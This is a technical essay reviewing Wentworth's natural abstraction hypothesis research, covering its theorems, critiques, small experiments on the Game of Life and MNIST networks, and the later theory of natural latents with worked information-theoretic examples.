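*KPD is a weak obstruction*, a later post, goes further and argues that short summaries are common outside exponential families once the variables can depend on each other. Suppose an instrument's noise level varies at random from day to day but is the same for all measurements taken on one day. The sum of one day's squared errors can contain everything those errors reveal about the instrument's typical noise, even if very large errors are far too common for an exponential family. Wentworth's version of KPD doesn't contradict this, because it assumes that each variable interacts directly with only a few others, and here the day's noise level affects them all. Which case real abstractions resemble more is an empirical question.

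### The conjectured form

A theorem about estimating parameters does not obviously apply to distant parts of a physical system. When a reader asked about the connection, Wentworth answered that if long-range correlations are low-dimensional, the whole distribution should be exponential apart from a few exceptions. He added that the theorem couldn't rule out high-dimensional correlations, but he hoped to find simple conditions that would. So he already knew in 2021 that something other than the theorem had to explain why the summary is short.

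His best guess in September was that all abstractions have roughly this form, again with a limited number of exceptions:

P(X | H) = (1/Z(H)) · exp(λ(H) · Σ fᵢ(X)) · P(X | H₀)

X is the detailed state of the system and H is the high-level description. H₀ is a reference value of H, chosen so that distant parts of the system are independent under P(X | H₀). Each fᵢ depends only on a small patch of the system. For a gas, H could be the temperature and fᵢ the energy of one molecule, and λ would depend on how far the temperature is from H₀.

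The conjecture connects the two theorems, because the deterministic constraints between any two blankets would be partial sums of the same local features fᵢ. A single list of these features would then cover every choice of nested blankets, even though different choices can give different summaries.

Statistical mechanics gave Wentworth a reason to believe this. Exponential families are also called maximum-entropy distributions because each is the most uncertain distribution with given averages for its features. For example, if all we know about a loaded die is that its average roll is 4.5 instead of 3.5, the maximum-entropy probabilities rise by a factor of about 1.45 from each face to the next, from 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six. If noise and chaos have wiped out all information about a system except a few conserved quantities, a distribution that assumes nothing beyond them seems a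 natural choice.

This is a plausibility argument, and the attempt to turn it into a theorem failed. In September 2021 Wentworth had rough arguments that depended on extra assumptions. On 18 May 2022 he posted an overview of the best arguments so far, in which he tried to connect the generalised theorem to information that survives when parts of a system are repeatedly redrawn at random. Later that year he mentioned a proof. By the March 2023 review he had told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof was wrong, and he gave an 80 per cent chance that the statement itself was false.

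The conjecture never became a working program either. In September 2021, Wentworth wrote that it was "tantalizingly close" to something he could code and test in fairly large simulations, and that he felt very close to a program that would take a simulation and return its abstractions. In his 2022 update, he reported that he basically didn't have the efficient algorithms he had hoped for by the middle of that year.

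### Soares's review

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published his own assessment in 2023, shortly after Chan, Lang and Jenner published theirs. He had questioned Wentworth at length and had worked on a similar idea himself. He liked the example of the gas, in which even a far more intelligent mind would have to rely on energy for long-term predictions unless it knew the starting state almost perfectly. Soares hoped that concepts such as "tree" and "window" might be useful to any mind in roughly the same way, but he found the technical work "oversold and underwhelming".

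Soares's most specific objection concerns the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. The theorem involves Θ, the information that makes distant parts of a system independent, and G, the summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to Θ. Wentworth had been arguing as though a small Θ guaranteed a small G, but it doesn't. The centre of a Cauchy distribution is one number, yet no short summary of the measurements keeps everything relevant to it. The theorem assumes a small G from the start, which Soares thought came close to assuming the conclusion. He wanted to know when and why a small G exists.

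Wentworth accepted this, calling it "a great big gap in the current theorems" and admitting that he had kept forgetting to distinguish the two. The concession is damaging because the exponential form was supposed to follow from the existence of a short summary, which the Telephone Theorem doesn't supply.

Soares also examined a related theorem about information that survives resampling. He found that it worked only with infinitely many variables, and he couldn't get a useful finite version from Wentworth. He objected that the theorem therefore didn't apply to windows, since the world contains only finitely many of them. He thought somebody could probably repair it.

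Soares was most exasperated by the gap between Wentworth's claims in English and his mathematics. For example, the Telephone Theorem post says its theorems show that human abstractions are estimates of deterministic constraints, and Soares said he couldn't trace this claim back to the proof. He considered a charitable reading, that Wentworth was only offering suggestive mathematics alongside separate beliefs, but Wentworth rejected it in a comment on a draft. Soares was still enthusiastic about the research direction in the end, though he expected that a looser definition would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that which ones a mind used would depend heavily on how it was built and trained.

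Wentworth defended his informality in his reply to Chan, Lang and Jenner. He argued that formal detail is worth adding only once a researcher has found the right formalism, and he knew he hadn't found it yet. That is a reasonable way to explore, but it required him to mark which claims he had proved, and he didn't always do so in the September update. In *The Lightcone Theorem*, Wentworth (2023) described the Telephone Theorem as his main foundation for the mathematics of natural abstraction over the previous year and a half, and proposed a replacement.

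## Trying the calculation on the Game of Life and on neural networks

Wentworth also made some small attempts to compute abstractions while the theory was running into these difficulties. His annual progress report, *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), describes two of them in one sentence each. He and another researcher, Jeffery Andrade, each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, which "basically did not work". He also tried to calculate "local" abstractions in a neural network that generates images, which "worked quite well".

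Wentworth hadn't written up either trial, and no write-up has turned up since. He later described the image trial, which succeeded, in comments on LessWrong, so readers know much more about it than about the other trial, which failed.

### What would success look like in the Game of Life?

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, runs on a grid of square cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

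Some patterns hold together under these rules. The best known is the glider, a group of five live cells that passes through four shapes and reappears after four steps, one cell further along the diagonal:

```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
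```

The rules of the Game of Life don't include gliders, but people who watch the game soon notice them. The game is therefore a good test of whether computed summaries match human concepts, because a program that returned gliders would have found them without using anything in the rules that points to them.

A region of 20 by 20 cells has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states. If it contains only one glider, the object's type, direction, phase (which of the four shapes it is in) and position are enough to predict everything it will do. Four directions, four phases and 324 positions make 5,184 possibilities, or about 12 bits instead of 400. Predicting the glider's effect on a distant region to the lower right takes even less information, because gliders heading in the other three directions never reach it. For a region with more objects, a successful program would return a list of them described in this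 way.

The answer also depends on what counts as far away. A two-by-two block of live cells on an empty board never changes and never affects anything outside its immediate surroundings. A summary for predicting the same region later has to include the block, but one for predicting a distant part of the board can leave it out unless something will hit it.

In a comment on the update, a reader asked which abstractions Wentworth and Andrade had been looking for and how the calculation had failed, but no answer has turned up. The size of the board, the starting patterns and the algorithm are unknown, and the two may have used different methods. "Basically did not work" could therefore mean several things. If the programs were too slow to finish, the trials are no evidence either way. If they finished and returned summaries almost as large as the region being summarized, that would count against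 abstractability. A short summary that had nothing to do with gliders would count against human-compatibility.

### Why might it have failed?

One possibility is that the method didn't suit the Game of Life. The linear approximation from *Computing Natural Abstractions* needs smooth dynamics, but the smallest possible change in Life is flipping a whole cell. Removing the glider's top cell at step 0 turns it into a motionless ring of six cells within three steps.

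Covariances can also miss a strong relationship entirely. Suppose each of a dead cell's eight neighbours is live with probability 3/8, independently of the others. The cell is then equally likely to come to life whether any particular neighbour is live or dead, so its next state has zero covariance with each neighbour and with every weighted sum of them. Yet the eight neighbours together completely determine that next state. The covariance is exactly zero only at a probability of 3/8, but the example shows how a linear search could fail even over a single step.

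The rules are also irreversible. A board with one live cell and an empty board both become empty after one step, so the present doesn't determine the past. Losing this information should make summaries shorter. But if the cells start out independent, two regions at the same moment are related only through their shared past, and a program may have to compute which pasts are possible. *Conway's Gradient of Life* (2020) describes finding an exact earlier board as a hard search problem. A board of 239 by 200 cells has 2^47,800 possible configurations.

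Movement may also have caused trouble. After eight steps, none of a glider's live cells is in the three-by-three square where it started, so a method that compares fixed regions has to recognise the same object in different cells. Two gliders that collide can also destroy each other, so a search for quantities that are conserved forever could exclude the glider for the same reason that the infinite limit excludes a gear's rotation.

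In the worst case, no method can succeed. According to Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life*, the game is Turing complete, so a suitable starting pattern can carry out any computation. Somebody could build a region that sends out a glider only if a certain program eventually stops, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. But randomly filled boards of ordinary size almost never contain such patterns, so they are unlikely to explain the failure.

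### The image generator

Wentworth later said that the network in the successful trial was "a little MNIST net", meaning a small one trained on a standard collection of handwritten digits. In another comment, he described an experiment on a simple generative model in enough detail to reconstruct the method. He didn't say explicitly that it was the trial in the update, but the descriptions match closely.

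A generative network of this kind turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. Wentworth computed the network's Jacobian, a table of how fast each pixel changes as each latent number changes, and took its singular value decomposition (SVD). Large singular values correspond to changes in the image that small adjustments of the latent vector easily produce, and values near zero correspond to changes that such adjustments can't produce.

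He tried this on two networks trained on the same data. For each network, he found a latent vector that produced approximately the same image, then compared the changes that the two networks could easily make to it. The changes were roughly the same.

Wentworth's other check was closer to the April 2021 experiment. He took the Jacobian of one patch of the image at a time to find which directions in the latent space affected it. A rough local version of the hypothesis predicts that two patches that don't touch will both depend strongly on the same few directions. Any other direction that strongly affects one patch should have little effect on the other. He reported that this prediction was "basically correct".

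A made-up network with three latent numbers and two patches, A and B, shows the pattern he was looking for. The table gives the effect of each latent number on each pixel.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, pixel 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| A, pixel 2 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| B, pixel 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| B, pixel 2 | 5 | 0 | −1 |

Latent 1 might control the thickness of the pen stroke, which affects both patches. Once it is fixed, A depends only on latent 2 and B only on latent 3, so neither patch carries any further information about the other. If the latent numbers vary slightly and independently with variance s², the covariance between the patches is

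Cov[A, B] = s² J_A J_Bᵀ

where J_A and J_B are the rows of the Jacobian for each patch. Every entry is 25s², so the rank is 1. This is the formula from the linear network, with the Jacobian in place of the matrix of total effects.

Linear pieces had failed in chaotic simulations, but an image generator is an easier case. Small differences have less opportunity to grow in the generator because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers once, whereas a simulation applies the same rule repeatedly.

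The result is still hard to interpret. If the latent vector had only ten numbers, no patch could depend on more than ten directions, so the network's design would make the summary short whatever the images looked like. Wentworth's description doesn't include the length of the latent vector, the number of shared directions or the threshold for a strong effect.

The agreement between networks is also weaker evidence for convergence than it may seem. Both networks had learned to produce the same kind of image, so their outputs could vary in similar ways even if the networks worked quite differently inside. A commenter made this objection, and Wentworth had already said that the experiment revealed little about the networks' internals. He described the whole exercise as "rough heuristic testing" and said that he hadn't carefully derived the predictions from his theory.

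He also had modest standards for success at the time, and was content to "move any stuff in any natural way at all". When he returned to image generators a couple of years later, he got results of about the same quality but was less satisfied, because by then he wanted to make specific changes, such as moving one person's head.

### The digit classifier

Before working with the generative model, Wentworth had tried another way to match features between networks, using a simple MNIST classifier, which identifies the digit in an image. He started with the directions in which changing the network's parameters would increase its errors fastest. For each direction, he planned to calculate what small change to the training images would push the trained parameters that way. If the method worked, these image changes would correspond to features that other networks had also learned.

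A few images that the network had misclassified, or had barely classified correctly, dominated all the effects. The phenomenon Wentworth had been looking for mattered little.

One possible reason is the way classifiers are usually trained. Each image affects the parameters roughly in proportion to the probability that the network assigns to wrong answers. If the network is 99.99 per cent sure of the right answer for one image and 50 per cent sure for another, the second has about 5,000 times as much influence at the output. A reader suggested weighting the images more evenly. Wentworth thought something like that might work, but he had moved on to the generative model without spending much time on it.

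The same reader had expected blank backgrounds to cause a different problem. If every image has the same background, a network can use any combination of background pixels as a constant. Nothing would make two networks use the same combination, so a feature found this way might not carry over from one to the other.

In 2023, Wentworth mentioned that he had run relatively simple checks on MNIST networks the previous summer, focusing on information at a distance. The generative trial fits this description, but he may have meant the classifier or another experiment that he never described.

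### The missed deadline

In December 2021, Wentworth hoped to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, so that engineers could apply them to interpretability while he worked on something else. A year later, he wrote in *The Plan − 2022 Update* that this "basically didn't happen".

He had spent less time than he expected on theory and practice. He had accepted almost every invitation to a conference or workshop in the first half of the year, which he later considered a mistake. He had also been training new researchers and writing introductory material. He wrote that the experiments had given him what he needed for the moment and that he was again "bottlenecked on theory". He considered this normal, because running an experiment and exploring the results took him a couple of weeks at most, while developing the theory took much longer.

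He thought the theory had advanced considerably faster than expected and its practical application mildly slower. He said this can be a sign that a theory is becoming detached from reality, but he thought the difference was too small to worry about yet. His next step was to implement the algorithms implied by his proof of the exponential form, but that proof turned out to be wrong.

### Was theory really the bottleneck?

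Chan, Lang and Jenner found the lack of major experiments worrying. By the time of their review, almost two years had passed since Wentworth announced the project, and three times in 2021 he had sounded optimistic about running experiments soon. They accepted that some experiments require theoretical work first, but they weren't sure that the theory had brought a major test much closer. They also thought interpretability researchers were already making progress on whether different networks learn the same features.

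Wentworth liked the experiments they suggested, including a design using MNIST, but he disagreed about priorities. He replied that he ran experiments to learn the right answers, not to produce an impressive proof for other people. He already had a lot of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was in a form others could check. For the details he was still working out, it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing.

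That concern is reasonable, since a bigger version of the April experiment, for example, would still have ranked channels by covariance instead of information. Wentworth wrote in *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) that the biggest problem with his mathematics before natural latents was that it handled approximation badly. The Game of Life trials could have failed for that reason even if the hypothesis is true.

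But small tests are a good way to find such problems, as Wentworth knew. On AXRP in 2022, he described a team he was mentoring that studied why trained networks divide into fairly separate modules. The team would propose a definition, test it in a real network, watch it fail and go back to the theory. He thought this was going extremely well. One of the three reviewers replied to him with a related warning that people can think constantly about important problems without getting concrete results that anybody can use.

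The need for better theory is a good reason to postpone a large test, but not to leave the small ones unpublished, especially when each took so little time. The Game of Life result is the bigger loss, because people already know what objects a good summary should contain. Wentworth wrote in his December 2021 plan that if a theory doesn't work in practice, "we're still confused". A page describing the method and its output could have helped other researchers work out whether the confusion lay in the algorithm, the definition of a summary or the hypothesis.

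## Checking whether a trained model has learned the same summary

Wentworth's third proposed experiment tests convergence by training a predictor on a simulated world and then looking inside it for the world's known abstractions. No record has turned up of his project running this experiment before the end of 2022. His comparison of two image generators came closest, but he had no independently computed summary to check them against.

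The experiment needs both a program that computes the correct summary and a test for whether a model contains it. By the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth could compute summaries only for linear systems. He had not explained in the original proposal how the test would work.

One way to check is with a probe, a simple function used to recover a known quantity from a network's internal activity. Suppose the right summary of 100 coin flips is the number of heads. A probe could recover that number perfectly from a layer that copies all 100 flips, even though the layer hasn't summarised anything. The experimenter therefore also has to check that the layer has dropped the order of the flips. If 60 came up heads and the layer stores only the total, nobody can use it to guess an individual flip correctly more than 60 per cent of the time. The network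 might also store the total without using it, so the experimenter could change the stored total and see whether the predictions change to match.

In *The Pragmascope Idea* (August 2022), Wentworth expected such comparisons to show that many architectures trained on the same environment learn subsets of the same summaries, which people would recognise as familiar concepts. He also expected two systems with the same summaries to predict the same things accurately on new data. A system would predict well when the tool had found the relevant concepts in it, and badly when it hadn't.

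That last prediction is especially useful because it tests the tool as well as the hypothesis. If a model could predict where gliders go but the tool found no concept of a glider in it, the tool would have missed something. The prediction about subsets is much weaker, since two systems could learn entirely different parts of a long list and still satisfy it.

### What would a bottleneck keep?

Both tools were available for the linear network of April 2021, because matrix algebra gives the summary and anyone can read the weights of a linear predictor. The following calculation, which Wentworth did not run, illustrates how a test could have worked.

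Let x be the 109 variables in neighbourhood 1 and y the 129 variables in neighbourhood 2, all with mean zero. The predictor compresses x into k numbers, h = Ax, and then predicts y as Bh. With k = 3, it has only 714 weights. Training adjusts them to minimise the average squared error, which splits into two parts:

E‖y − BAx‖² = E‖y − E[y | x]‖² + E‖E[y | x] − BAx‖²

The first part is noise that no predictor can remove. Training can reduce only the second, and the best way to do that is to reproduce the k patterns with the largest variance in E[y | x], the predictable part of y. Statisticians call this reduced-rank regression. The patterns are the leading eigenvectors of

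Cov[Y, X] Cov[X, X]⁻¹ Cov[X, Y]

If k equals the exact rank, the second part of the error falls to zero and h is an exact summary.

The individual numbers in h have no fixed meaning, because multiplying A by any invertible matrix M and B by M⁻¹ leaves every prediction the same. A test should therefore compare the set of all weighted sums of the numbers in h with the corresponding set for the computed summary.

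*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) discusses a broader version of this problem. A well-known negative result shows that recovering the true hidden variables behind a data set is generally impossible. For example, if two hidden variables are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, then so are their sum and difference, each divided by √2. A learner can't determine from the data alone which pair the simulation used. The paper avoids the impossibility result by treating all variables as finite strings of bits, as a computer does. Wentworth's definition avoids some of the difficulty because it depends only on which values of X lead to the same predictions about Y.

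If k is smaller than the rank, the predictor has to leave something out. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1, each affects one output, and the bottleneck has a single unit.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | y₁ = 10x₁ + noise | y₂ = x₂ + noise |
| Noise variance | 300 | 0.01 |
| Output variance explained by x | 100 | 1 |
| Correlation between x and y | 0.5 | 0.995 |
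| Information (nats) | 0.14 | 2.31 |
| Total squared error if the unit keeps this channel | 301.01 | 400.01 |

The predictor keeps channel 1 and loses 94 per cent of the information. More training wouldn't help, because keeping channel 1 already minimises squared error. The covariances are 10 and 1, so the singular value method from April also ranks channel 1 first. Comparing the predictor with that method would show perfect agreement, even though both select the channel with much less information.

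Which channel the predictor keeps depends on its training objective. If both outputs are rescaled to variance 1, the predictor keeps channel 2 instead, because channel 1 explains 0.25 of its output's variance and channel 2 explains 0.99. It also keeps channel 2 if it has to estimate the noise in each output and is scored on the probability it assigns to the true values. If the outputs are correlated, the rescaling must also remove those correlations, as canonical correlation analysis does.

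A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* had urged Wentworth to think about the biases that come from both the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) and the learning algorithm, and suggested that a convergence theorem might need conditions on both. Deep networks, for instance, seem less biased than human perception towards responding smoothly to small changes in input, which leaves them vulnerable to tiny alterations designed to fool them.

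### A design using handwritten digits

In an appendix to their March 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner sketched an experiment on MNIST, the collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits that Wentworth had used in his unpublished checks. They wanted to know whether a mathematically defined summary of the pixels would be something a person would recognise, ideally the digit itself.

The experiment starts by training a generative model to estimate the probability of any image, and then freezing it. A second function, Λ, takes an image X and returns a summary. At first Λ returns the whole image. Training then shrinks the information in Λ(X) while keeping this quantity close to zero for every pixel i:

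I(Xᵢ; all other pixels | Λ(X))

Once Λ(X) is known, the rest of the image should provide almost no further information about any single pixel. The full image trivially meets this condition, so the question is how much Λ can discard before the condition fails.

The optimistic guess was that Λ would sort images into ten classes, one for each digit. Someone who uncovers half an image and sees that it looks like a six can predict much of the other half. If they already know it's a six, they learn less from the visible half, but a slanted stroke there still suggests a slanted stroke in the other half. Λ was therefore expected to keep the digit plus some information about style. With ten equally common digits and two equally common slants, that would make 20 classes, or about 4.3 bits. A suggested follow-up was to repeat the experiment on images of a single digit, where only style should remain.

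The other half of the design looks for information that the image stores redundantly. A model learns to predict each pixel from all the others, and a program repeatedly uses its predictions to redraw the image one pixel at a time. If an image of a six still looks like a six after many rounds, the digit's identity has survived. The authors hoped that the surviving information would match Λ, which would support Wentworth's claim that the two definitions identify the same information.

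They were frank about the weaknesses:

- Λ could contain the digit in a form that nobody can read, and it would be hard to distinguish this from a summary with no human meaning.
- The writer's intentions and style aren't pixels. The data therefore lack the sparse network of causes that the Telephone Theorem needs, and the experiment couldn't test that theorem.
- The generative model might give high probability to images that don't look like digits. The experiment would then be measuring the model's mistakes.
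- The training objective has 784 separate information terms, one for each pixel, and might be too expensive to compute or fail to train well.
- Training might stop at a summary that isn't the smallest. To check, the researchers would have to train further summaries and compare them, with no principled way of knowing when they had tried enough.

They offered the design as a starting point and warned against simply implementing it. The design would also need another step to test convergence, because Λ is trained specifically to satisfy the definition. It is harder to determine whether a network trained for some other purpose contains the same information.

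A LessWrong commenter suggested a test using two networks. One would learn variables that make its inputs independent, and the other would try to solve various tasks using only those variables. If ordinary networks rely on the same abstractions, the combined system should do about as well as an ordinary network trained on the full inputs. The commenter expected the test to work only with several tasks, because a network can often solve a single task without learning all the abstractions in the data.

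### Later experiments on learners

No later experiment that explicitly tests the natural abstraction hypothesis in this way has turned up either. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the research agenda, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on it full time. The recent outputs it lists are mostly theoretical, and none of their titles indicates an experiment that trains a model and then inspects it. Other researchers have run related experiments for other purposes. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023), for instance, tests the hypothesis that networks trained to predict or reconstruct their inputs come to represent the hidden structure behind the data.

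A network's design can affect how clearly it represents known variables. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) trained small image networks on pictures of objects with two possible shapes and two possible colours, using 1,000 examples per class. The object's size and orientation and the colours of the floor and walls varied at random. Over 20 random starts, the final layers of deeper networks scored higher on a measure of "abstraction", while larger initial weights lowered the maximum score. In an eight-layer network, later layers scored higher than earlier ones.

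The measure seems to concern how a network arranges the variables internally, rather than how far their information travels. The result still matters for tests of convergence, because two networks can learn from the same world and differ in how easy it is to find its variables inside them. A negative result from one architecture would therefore be weak evidence against convergence.

Evidence on whether separate networks agree is mixed. In their review, Chan, Lang and Jenner cited a 2023 experiment by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in which networks learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. The networks learned different representations, and in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order. This counts against a strong form of convergence, because the task has a simple, exactly known structure.

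*Convergent World Representations* (2026) reports more agreement when networks learn several tasks at once. Models trained on non-overlapping sets of tasks developed similar internal geometry, which fits the LessWrong commenter's expectation. The researchers then added new cities to models that had already trained on every task. Fine-tuning on some tasks, which they call divergent, made the models worse at fitting the new cities into the existing representation and at generalising. The researchers designed the experiment to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a related idea that AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality.

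Networks might also agree because of their training data. *An Ontology of Representations*, a LessWrong essay that criticises both hypotheses, notes that much of the evidence comes from vision models trained on photographs people took of everyday scenes. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also chose what satellites and scanners record. The essay accepts that networks converge to some extent and disputes only the inference that they are discovering categories any intelligent observer would share.

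A commenter on the essay reported results that support each side. When a model could memorise its training text, it reached 97 per cent accuracy on that text but learned nothing that transferred to new material. When the text was too large to memorise, the same architecture reached only about 43 per cent but learned concepts it could apply to unseen novels. Shuffling the order of events removed 95 per cent of the signal, which suggests that the model had learned something about how events follow one another. These are brief claims in a comment and carry less weight than a full experiment. They suggest, however, that pressure to compress may matter as much as the data.

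A simulation can separate these explanations better than photographs can, because the experimenter controls what each learner sees. In the linear network, one predictor could learn to predict neighbourhood 2 from neighbourhood 1, while another learned to predict neighbourhood 3 from neighbourhood 1 using separate samples. A match between their bottlenecks then couldn't come from shared examples or targets. Wentworth's April calculation gave two matching directions for these pairs, so the experimenter would know roughly what to expect. Repeating the test with nonlinear predictors and different loss functions and bottleneck sizes would show whether the match depends on how the learner is built.

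## Replacing exact summaries with natural latents

Wentworth's 2020 definition keeps every distinction that has any effect on a distant prediction, so the summary is hard to compute and often far too large. He replaced this definition with one based on redundant information in February 2022, then tried minimal latents later that year. At the end of 2023 he settled on natural latents, whose error is measured in bits.

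### Information that survives resampling

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes that good abstractions are facts repeated across many parts of a system. For example, a person can learn from almost any pencil that pencils usually have a wooden body and a graphite core, and any small patch of a spinning gear gives a good estimate of the whole gear's speed.

To find them, Wentworth discards the value of one variable and draws a new one from its distribution given all the others. He repeats this many times, with one variable after another. Information survives only if the remaining variables also contain it at every step. Statisticians already use this procedure, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, to sample from complicated distributions.

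His smallest example has two variables, a coin flip and a written record of it. If the record is always right, redrawing either variable from the other always gives the original outcome, no matter how many redraws there are. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each redraw has a 10 per cent chance of changing the outcome, and after 100 redraws the correlation with the original is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

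The summary in the Telephone Theorem can depend on the direction in which information travels. Redundancy solved this problem because the quantities that survive resampling are the same for every direction. Wentworth argued that if variables interact directly only with their neighbours, distant variables are independent given those quantities. Information that crosses many layers must be computable from each layer, so resampling preserves it.

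He wrote that this left abstractability "basically proven", but conceded that he hadn't addressed the dimension of the summary, even though the claim is that this dimension is low. He also thought the calculation had become roughly tractable, but it was still too slow for the large models where he expected interesting results, so he wasn't ready to run tests.

### Minimal latents

Wentworth next approached the problem from the learner's side. A latent variable, or latent, is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. General facts about trees, for example, explain why individual trees resemble each other. He required the individual trees to be independent given the latent, so that anyone who knows it learns nothing more about one tree by looking at another.

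Many latents meet this requirement, including a useless one that lists every fact about every tree. Wentworth wanted the smallest one, whose information every other valid latent must also contain. Two learners could then use quite different latents and still have this information in common.

This search again finds redundant information. With only two trees, X₁ and X₂, a learner could use X₁ as the latent, because once X₁ is known, looking at it again reveals nothing more about X₂. The learner could also use X₂. Each tree must therefore contain all of the minimal latent's information. With more trees, the same argument applies to any collection of all but one of them.

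A minimal latent exists only when the redundant information makes the trees independent. But two oaks resemble each other in ways that general facts about trees don't explain. Wentworth therefore allowed exceptions, requiring only that any finite set of variables be nearly independent of all but finitely many of the others. This condition rules nothing out in a finite system, because the exceptions can include every other variable.

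### Why infinite limits were a problem

Resampling has a similar difficulty. If a finite system has no impossible states, enough redraws eventually erase everything about where it started.

Wentworth's example is a stick that somebody has measured many times. The procedure redraws the stick's length from the measurements, then redraws the measurements from the length, and repeats. With 10,000 measurements, each with a typical error of 1 millimetre, the average drifts by about 0.14 millimetres in 100 rounds and 1.4 millimetres in 10,000 rounds. Because more measurements slow the drift, the procedure preserves information about the length if the number of measurements goes to infinity before the number of rounds, but loses it if the order is reversed.

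Wentworth wrote that he handled such subtleties "mainly by ignoring them and hoping a mathematician comes along". That is tolerable in a proof sketch, but a simulation has a fixed number of variables, and the person running it has to decide when to stop.

In the 2023 exchange about their review, Chan, Lang and Jenner told Wentworth that most of the work would be turning his ideas into nontrivial statements about finite systems. He admitted that their instincts might be better than his, because the finite case had been harder than he expected when he wrote most of the posts they reviewed.

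### Two conditions with errors in bits

*Natural Latents: The Math* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) was the first version to handle approximation well. David Lorell had become Wentworth's main collaborator by then. For two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, a natural latent Λ has to satisfy two conditions. They are easiest to state in the form that Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use in *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*:

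- Mediation: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε_med. Once someone knows Λ, the two parts share at most ε_med bits of information.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε_red. Someone who sees either part alone has at most ε_red bits of uncertainty left about Λ.

Together, the two conditions require a latent to contain enough information to explain what the parts share, but not so much that it can't be read off each part separately.

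*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) illustrates natural latents with a pair of drawings. Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy of only the green lines. Bob then adds his own purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent because they can be seen in either picture and the purple lines in one picture are independent of those in the other.

In most systems neither part identifies the latent perfectly. Suppose the latent Λ is a coin's probability of heads, equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and somebody flips the coin in two batches of 100. The flips are independent given Λ, so ε_med is zero.

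We find ε_red by counting the heads in one batch. If there are k heads, the odds in favour of a bias of 0.6 are 1.5^(2k − 100) to 1.

| Heads in the batch | Probability that the bias is 0.6 | Remaining uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 52 | 0.835 | 0.646 |
| 55 | 0.983 | 0.125 |
| 60 | 0.9997 | 0.004 |

Guessing the bias from whichever side came up more often is wrong about 2.2 per cent of the time. The remaining uncertainty, averaged over all possible counts and weighted by their probability, is 0.083 bits. The bias started with 1 bit of uncertainty, so either batch removes about 92 per cent of it.

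The exact summary of the first batch would be its number of heads, because each count leads to a slightly different prediction about the second batch. That summary has 101 possible values and an entropy of about 5.3 bits. The natural latent has two values and an entropy of 1 bit, but it introduces a small error.

Extra precision can ruin a natural latent. If Λ were the total number of heads in all 200 flips, redundancy would fail because one batch couldn't determine the total. Mediation would fail too, because anyone who knew the total and the count in one batch could subtract to get the other count. *Natural Latents: The Math* makes the same point about the average frequencies of many die rolls, and warns that the hardest mistakes to spot in using natural latents tend to come from such small amounts of information.

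Batch size matters. If each batch were a single flip, either flip would leave 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the bias, so the bias would fail the redundancy condition. A latent with no content would work instead, because two single flips share only about 0.001 bits of information. Wentworth and Lorell note that for some other systems, no latent meets both conditions to within a given error. The general error bound also gets worse as the number of parts grows, so for 1,000 die rolls, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

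When both errors are zero, a natural latent is a deterministic constraint like those in the Telephone Theorem, with the added requirement that the parts be independent once its value is known. If doubling mod 1 is paired with a second variable that never changes, an observer with ordinary measuring instruments would correctly find that the constant variable is the natural latent between distant moments. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case as a system that conserves one component over some period while the rest mixes thoroughly.

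### How one learner's concept determines another's

The main theorem concerns two latents for the same observations. One of them, Λ, mediates between X₁ and X₂. The other, Λ′, is redundant, so either part nearly determines it. The theorem states that Λ then nearly determines Λ′:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Intuitively, the two parts share information only through Λ. Both parts contain Λ′, so the information in Λ′ must have come through Λ and should be recoverable from it.

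Wentworth and Lorell prove this by manipulating diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a LessWrong post, restates the proof in the language of information theory, and a short derivation in that language starts by splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ into two pieces:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ)

H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁) is the uncertainty left about Λ′ once Λ and X₁ are both known. It is at most ε_red, because knowing X₁ alone already leaves at most ε_red.

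I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) is what X₁ adds about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ. Giving that person X₂ as well can't make the shared information smaller, so

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂)

Mediation limits I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) to at most ε_med. The last term can't exceed the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once X₂ is known, which is at most ε_red. Adding the three limits gives the theorem.

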